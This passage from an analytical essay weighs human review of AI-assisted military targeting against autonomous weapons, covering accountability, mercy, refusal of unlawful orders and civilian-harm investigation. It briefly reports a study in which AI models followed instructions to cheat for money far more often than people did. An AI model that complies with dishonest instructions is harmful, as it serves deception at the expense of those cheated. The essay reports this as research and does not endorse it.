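- Operators must be able to supervise a system, step in or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails.
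- The system must give its controllers adequate monitoring data.
- The military must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.
- A central repository must collect system failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

The records and the repository would do the most to improve review. The records would help an army measure how many errors its reviewers catch, and the repository could preserve accounts of near misses like the false report about the Chinese ship. The bill would also have the Pentagon's testing office check that systems work against adversaries who adapt, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee supported autonomy and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

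The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the defense bill on December 8, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). Negotiators often change or drop a committee's provisions, so the June draft is not a reliable guide to what will become law.

The president gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. On September 16, Oliverio's report still cited the 2023 version, which requires human judgment but does not clearly define it. At the hearing Oliverio covered, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to ask how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterward. Those questions apply equally to autonomous weapons and to software that advises people.

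### Finding out what strikes hit

Test cases can show that reviewers catch the errors their supervisors thought of. To learn which errors get through in practice, an army has to investigate its strikes, including ones that nobody has complained about.

Comparing two review arrangements takes many investigations, because wrong strikes may be rare. If 2 percent of strikes were wrong under one arrangement and 1 percent under another, investigators would need to examine about 2,300 strikes under each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The United States carried out more than enough strikes in Iran for such a comparison, but it has been reducing the staff who could make it.

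In 2022 the Pentagon launched a program to reduce civilian harm, which included mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) states that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

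Even the Minab inquiry has moved slowly. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official said the later delay arose because they needed to examine failures that went back years. That may justify a longer investigation, but other commands that use the same databases needed the main lessons immediately.

Britain also appears to do little of this work. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticizes the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans to automate more of its targeting. Britain's air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria began in 2014, and by 2023 the ministry had acknowledged only one civilian death from it.

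Outside groups can supply some of the missing information. Airwars, for example, has published its own count of the dead and wounded at Minab. But such groups can't see what the software recommended or what a reviewer rejected, and the armed forces that hold those records often don't know who was in the building. Armed forces could learn much more by matching their targeting records with outside investigators' findings, even if they had to keep some results secret.

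## Is there reason to keep a human who adds no accuracy?

If tests showed that an autonomous weapon makes as many wrong strikes as an AI-assisted human, even a modest moral reason could decide between them. If the weapon makes fewer, keeping the human may lead to more civilian deaths, so the reason would have to be much stronger. People who want to keep the human argue that a human can choose to spare a lawful target and might refuse an unlawful order, that someone must answer for the strike, and that the person attacked is owed a human decision.

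These reasons matter most when a weapon attacks people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2018) described concerns about lost human agency, responsibility and dignity as most acute in that case. The same concerns hardly apply to a ship's automatic gun firing at an incoming missile, because the target is not a person who could be owed mercy.

### The freedom not to attack

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons could follow the law of war better than soldiers do. They argue that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, and that a soldier can always decide not to shoot.

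Their main example is a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. An enemy soldier, probably carrying a message, jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but held his fire, partly because a man holding up his trousers was visibly "a fellow-creature".

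Shany and Shereshevsky value the soldier's choice itself, even when it is made on a whim. They don't rest their case on compassion, since soldiers also feel anger and cruelty. They argue that as long as a person decides, the attacker can step outside the role of soldier and the target can hope to live, but once an autonomous weapon takes over, neither can reasonably believe that another outcome is possible. They also fear that such weapons would use all the force the law allows, against every lawful target, all the time.

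A commander could prevent some of this by launching only ten drones when there are a hundred lawful targets, or by programming them to ignore soldiers who are bathing. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon built for restraint would weaken their argument, but they see few signs that states plan to build one.

Another problem with the appeal to an open outcome is that chance can provide one too. A weapon that spared one lawful target in 20 at random would give every target some hope, but nobody would have shown mercy. If random sparing seems to lack what matters in Orwell's story, then what matters is that someone considered the man and decided to let him live.

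A human reviewer has to see a person to notice a reason to spare him, and a reviewer who has only a name and coordinates can't. Better machine perception could help, because a sharp live image might show an analyst that the men beside a launcher are carrying a wounded friend. But a good view doesn't make people merciful, since Russian drone pilots use theirs to hunt civilians.

### Who can fairly be blamed?

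A human decision also seems to ensure that someone answers for a wrong strike, though the person closest to the machine may take the blame without having had much control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technological system at their own expense.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps. Headlines blamed human error, although the control room's design had misled the operators and managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. *Unsafe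 at any AUC* (2026) describes the same pattern in medicine, where a nurse gets the blame for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous advice about drugs.

Targeting staffs could easily end up in this position. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide and must answer for AI recommendations that the commander neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit.

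Blaming a reviewer is fair only if the reviewer could have known about the error and prevented it. Suppose software labels a farm truck as a rocket launcher. If the reviewer had ten minutes, photographs from the day before and the authority to stop the attack, but didn't look at the photographs, the reviewer deserves blame. If the reviewer had 20 seconds and saw only the label, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job. The reviewer may still share some of it for continuing to approve strikes while knowing that the checks could not catch such errors.

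Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how limited choices affect a supervisor's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software offered each participant all six possible actions or only four, two or one of them, and participants could also reject every action offered. Those offered a single action decided more accurately, because the software had left them the right one, but they felt less responsible when the drone finally crashed. They did not hold the software or its developer more responsible, so they assigned part of the responsibility to no one.

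In the experiment, people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. This suggests a choice between approving and rejecting a strike could be enough to keep a reviewer feeling responsible. Participants could not save the drone by rejecting every action, whereas a targeting reviewer who rejects a strike does stop it. But a reviewer can feel responsible without being able to judge well, and one who lacks information has no good basis for rejecting a strike.

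People higher up may also feel less responsible. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that confidence scores and procedures can act as a "moral car wash", letting leaders see violence as technically authorized rather than as their own act.

A commander can be clearly responsible for an autonomous weapon's strikes without a person approving each one. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) gives the example of someone who sets an office thermostat and forgets that a visiting colleague will fall ill in a cold room. The thermostat adjusts itself, but the person who set it is at fault. Similarly, a commander who chooses a weapon's target type, area and time limit can be held responsible for what it does within those limits. Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith, and the commander must also understand how the weapon behaves. If both conditions hold, accountability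 is a weak reason to add an approver. A government can compensate a victim's family whether or not any individual is to blame.

### Refusing an unlawful order

The comparison so far depends on commanders giving lawful orders. If a government orders an attack on the civilians of a village, a person might refuse, whereas an autonomous weapon with better perception will find more of the civilians.

The closest experimental evidence is about cheating, which is very different from killing. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes studies published in 2025 in which people and AI models received instructions to cheat for money. In a die-rolling game, 42 percent of people and 93 percent of machines complied with fully dishonest instructions. In a tax game, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. The models date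 from 2023 and 2024, and they complied much less when cheating was explicitly forbidden, so newer models may behave differently.

In the same studies, people were less honest when they delegated to a machine. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 percent were honest when they could give the machine a general goal, such as maximizing profit. If commanders respond similarly, some who would not order a soldier to shoot the people in an area might give an autonomous weapon a vague order to clear it.

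Engineers can program a weapon with rules, such as a ban on attacking marked hospitals, that fear or exhaustion would not weaken. But a government that controls the software can delete those rules, whereas it needs the cooperation of any human reviewers it depends on. If each of 20 reviewers independently had a 10 percent chance of refusing an order, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one would refuse. The real protection is smaller because soldiers influence one another and an army can replace anyone who refuses, but even one refusal can alert other officers or the public.

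Reviewers can also become too detached to refuse a target. Someone who approves targets from a list all day may start to do it mechanically, which *Crimes of Dispassion* raises as one of its concerns about systematic killing.

### What is the person attacked owed?

Heyns (2017), a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called attacks by autonomous weapons "death by algorithm". In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, Heyns argued that the victim becomes an object to be destroyed and cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. The UN Human Rights Committee, whose members then included Heyns and Shany, took up part of this concern in 2019. It said that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, and that states should not use them until they have established that doing so is lawful.

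A soldier asleep in a barracks can no more appeal to the crew of a distant cruise missile than to an autonomous weapon. In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Leveringhaus examines arguments from responsibility, dignity and human agency, and concludes that some of them fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones and that the main problem at present is unpredictability.

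A defender of Heyns could answer that somebody at least examined the barracks and thought about who was inside. That is often true, but this answer implies that the victim is owed real consideration, which an artillery crew firing at a map square or a hurried reviewer may not give. Article 36, the organization that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", accepts this implication in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*. It wants states to stop using AI to recommend targets as well, until new rules are in place.

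### Why should civilians bear the cost?

In the earlier worked example, AI-assisted humans made one more wrong strike per 100 attacks than the autonomous weapon. In a campaign of 13,000 attacks, like the one in Iran, keeping the humans would mean 130 more wrong strikes, and 390 more civilian deaths if each of those strikes killed three civilians.

A defender of autonomy can object that civilians die to preserve a freedom not to shoot that benefits soldiers who want to keep their humanity and enemy soldiers who might be spared, and can ask how anyone would justify those deaths to the civilians' families. Heller, who expects machines eventually to follow the law better than soldiers do, finds it ethically problematic to reject weapons that would cause fewer civilian casualties. He adds that compassion comes with bias and anger, and that sparing a lawful target can backfire. For example, the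 man Orwell let go might have killed someone the next day. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could override their argument.

Article 36 replies that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm seen in real wars, where AI has so far brought more attacks with little human evaluation. That is a good reason to demand evidence of those benefits before fielding a weapon, but it leaves open what to do if such evidence is found.

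A better reply is to give the person only a veto. If the software nominates the same targets either way, a veto cannot add wrong strikes, as the earlier model of review showed. The 130 additional wrong strikes would therefore not occur. A veto also addresses much of Heller's point about emotion, because an angry reviewer could not add a target, while a compassionate one could still spare someone.

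The harm then comes from missed targets. Suppose 5 percent of 13,000 nominations are wrong, and a reviewer with no skill rejects 5 percent of good and bad nominations alike. Using the earlier assumptions, that a wrong strike kills three civilians and one person dies for every five launchers missed, the vetoes would save about 97 people and lead to about 123 deaths. The net loss is 26 lives instead of 390. If every missed target led to a death, the net loss would be about 520, so a veto is much easier to justify when the army can attack again later.

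A soldier's freedom to choose or a target's hope can hardly justify even 26 deaths. A stronger reason to keep human reviewers is that they might refuse an order, which protects civilians too. Preventing a single deliberate attack on a crowded market could save more than 26 people. The strength of this reason depends on how likely the government is to order such an attack, and on whether its reviewers would recognize it and refuse.

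### What a nominal approver provides

Shany and Shereshevsky ask very little of the reviewer. They hold that the formal ability to choose is enough, even for soldiers who routinely defer to software, because deferring is itself a choice. They point out that courts hold soldiers criminally responsible despite the heavy pressures of war. By this standard, even the 20-second approvals that officers described in the Lavender case would preserve human choice. But an approver who learns only that the target is male can hardly find a reason to spare him, as Orwell did when he chose not to shoot an enemy soldier.

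Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, a 2026 article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, demands much more than a human's presence. The title refers to the AI company Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons. Villar worries that such a line makes the mere presence of a human look like the main safeguard. The article distinguishes control, which includes the ability to intervene, from judgment, which means assessing whether a particular attack is lawful in its circumstances. When software supplies a finished target profile, Villar argues, the operator lacks the context needed for judgment and contributes only "nominal input". The public may still take the operator's approval as proof that someone tried to protect civilians, which gives the attack undeserved legitimacy.

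An analyst who can open the original images and compare them with other sources can still judge a finished profile, so Villar goes too far in suggesting that such profiles prevent any judgment. The criticism applies fully when the analyst lacks the time or access to make those checks.

| Reason for keeping a human | Is a nominal approver enough? | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal freedom not to attack | Yes | The ability to say no |
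| Mercy toward a lawful target | Rarely | A view of the person, and permission to spare them |
| Someone to answer for the strike | On paper, but often unfairly | Time, information and authority |
| Refusal of an unlawful order | Only if the order is obviously unlawful | Knowledge of who is being attacked, and protection from punishment |
| A human decision owed to the target | No, if it means real consideration | Time to consider this particular person |

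A human who approves strikes in name only can be worse than none. The same people die as with an autonomous weapon, but the human's presence reassures the public, makes commanders feel less responsible, and may leave a junior officer to take the blame. An army that openly used an autonomous weapon would at least have to defend the weapon's error rate and the limits its commander set. The main advantage of a nominal approver is the chance to stop a glaring mistake, such as an attack on a building listed as a hospital. If an army cannot give its reviewers the time and information to do more than that, it should hold the system to the standards it would apply to an autonomous weapon.
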